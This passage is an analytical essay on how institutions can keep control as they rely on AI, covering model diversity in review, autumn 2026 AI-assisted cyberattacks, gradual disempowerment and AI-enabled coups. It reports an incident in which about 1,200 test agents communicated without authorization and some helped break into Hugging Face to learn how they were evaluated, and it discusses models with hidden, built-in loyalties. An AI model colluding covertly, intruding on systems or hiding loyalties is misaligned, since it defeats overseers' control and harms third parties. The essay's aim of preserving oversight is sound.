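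A more independent model may be older or weaker, so an institution may have to choose between independence and capability. Suppose the best model catches 90% of ordinary frauds but none that the adversary has rehearsed against it, while a weaker, unrelated model catches 60% of each kind. If their errors on ordinary frauds are independent, using both models catches 96% of those and 60% of the rehearsed ones. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording their judgments before they see one another's. Keeping the choice of models secret would also make rehearsal harder.

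An institution that relies on many similar agents could also lose control of a large part of its workforce at once. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. An agency would be in serious trouble if that share of its employees worked against it.

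### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Computer security is an early real-world test because attackers and defenders both use AI. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But Horne also said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. At that point, experts had not seen a matching increase in attacks that exploited such flaws.

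Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated tools originally meant for testing defenses, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The NCSC found the tools faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers without them. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future versions might not be.

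The NCSC said none of the weaknesses was new and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary defenses remain useful against AI. But the victims had not followed that practice, even though the advice was freely available. The agency can only judge attacks that someone has noticed, so its finding may not apply to more careful attackers.

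Defenders who use AI face obstacles that attackers can ignore. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". A criminal may not care if their AI crashes a hospital's server, but the hospital cannot let its own AI take that risk. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon therefore expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defenses struggled to keep pace.

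The Record reports in *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* that Britain plans to respond with Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. According to one comment in SecurityWeek, old equipment and slow patching will keep most organizations from defending themselves at machine speed. A flaw that an AI finds in minutes may stay open for months if nobody can shut down the affected equipment to repair it.

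The rise in attacks might be temporary. RUSI, a British defense think tank, notes that people also worried about automated hacking tools in the 2000s. Attackers used the tools, but so did serious defenders, and the greatest disruption often came before defenders had adapted. That pattern is less reassuring if much better tools arrive every few months, because defenders may never finish adapting.

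The autumn attackers mostly used cheap models, but in the AI Security Institute's test the most advanced models also broke into the better-protected network. When the institute published that result in December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks for every organization. Good practice stopped or could have stopped most of what criminals tried in the autumn, but that is weak evidence that it would stop a misaligned frontier AI.

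### Replacing the people who could refuse

An institution can shorten its delay by handing more work to AI, but this may remove people who could have restrained it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that it could happen without any AI revolt:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
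2. Competition rewards organizations that replace people with cheaper and more capable AI.
3. As organizations depend less on people, they have less reason to respond to them.
4. People then have less influence over the laws and companies that could slow the replacement.

Each decision to replace an employee with AI might make sense on its own and improve the institution's performance. An agency could therefore become more capable as a whole while losing the employees who would notice that it had begun to serve the wrong purpose.

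*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organization Forethought, describes a more deliberate danger. People who try to seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. The paper warns that leaders could replace such people with AI systems loyal to them personally. A developer or insider could also build secret loyalties into AI that other organizations later adopt, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself.

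Suppose a coup needs 500 officials, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is over 99%. If copies of one AI model do the same jobs and either all expose the plot or all stay silent, the chance of exposure is 1%. Real officials are less independent, since plotters choose people they trust. The experiments with copies also show that copies don't always act alike. Even so, replacing varied people with one model probably makes leaks less likely.

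Institutions could train AI to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. An AI has no family to threaten and no career to protect, so it might refuse more reliably than a frightened official. But if the training fails or someone has tampered with it, every copy may obey. Using models from several developers would reduce that risk. Outside auditors could also look for hidden loyalties, though a capable model might conceal them.

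Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge because more and more jobs will consist of instructing and controlling AI. They think market forces will drive this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That is a good reason to expect companies to prevent expensive errors, but a weaker reason to expect them to pay for employees who can resist the chief executive. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan himself imagined chief executives leaving most or all big decisions to AI. They would keep the legal right to refuse but might gradually lose the knowledge needed to use it well.

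People who object also need to know that others share their objection. Weyl calls this common knowledge and illustrates it with "The Emperor's New Clothes", in which everyone can see the truth but nobody acts on it until a child says it aloud. AI can help create common knowledge. Weyl cites Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people where groups with different views agree. Polis could let employees discover that many of them distrust an order, but it would be less useful in an agency that had replaced most of its employees with AI.

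An agency could preserve some of this human knowledge by having people decide a random share of cases themselves, without seeing the AI's answer. The staff would keep their skills, and comparing their decisions with the AI's would sometimes reveal a problem. An agency with 10,000 cases a day would need 63 full-time employees to decide one in twenty this way, at an hour per case. If it were under pressure to cut costs, it might see these employees as an unnecessary expense, especially if the AI had seemed reliable for years.
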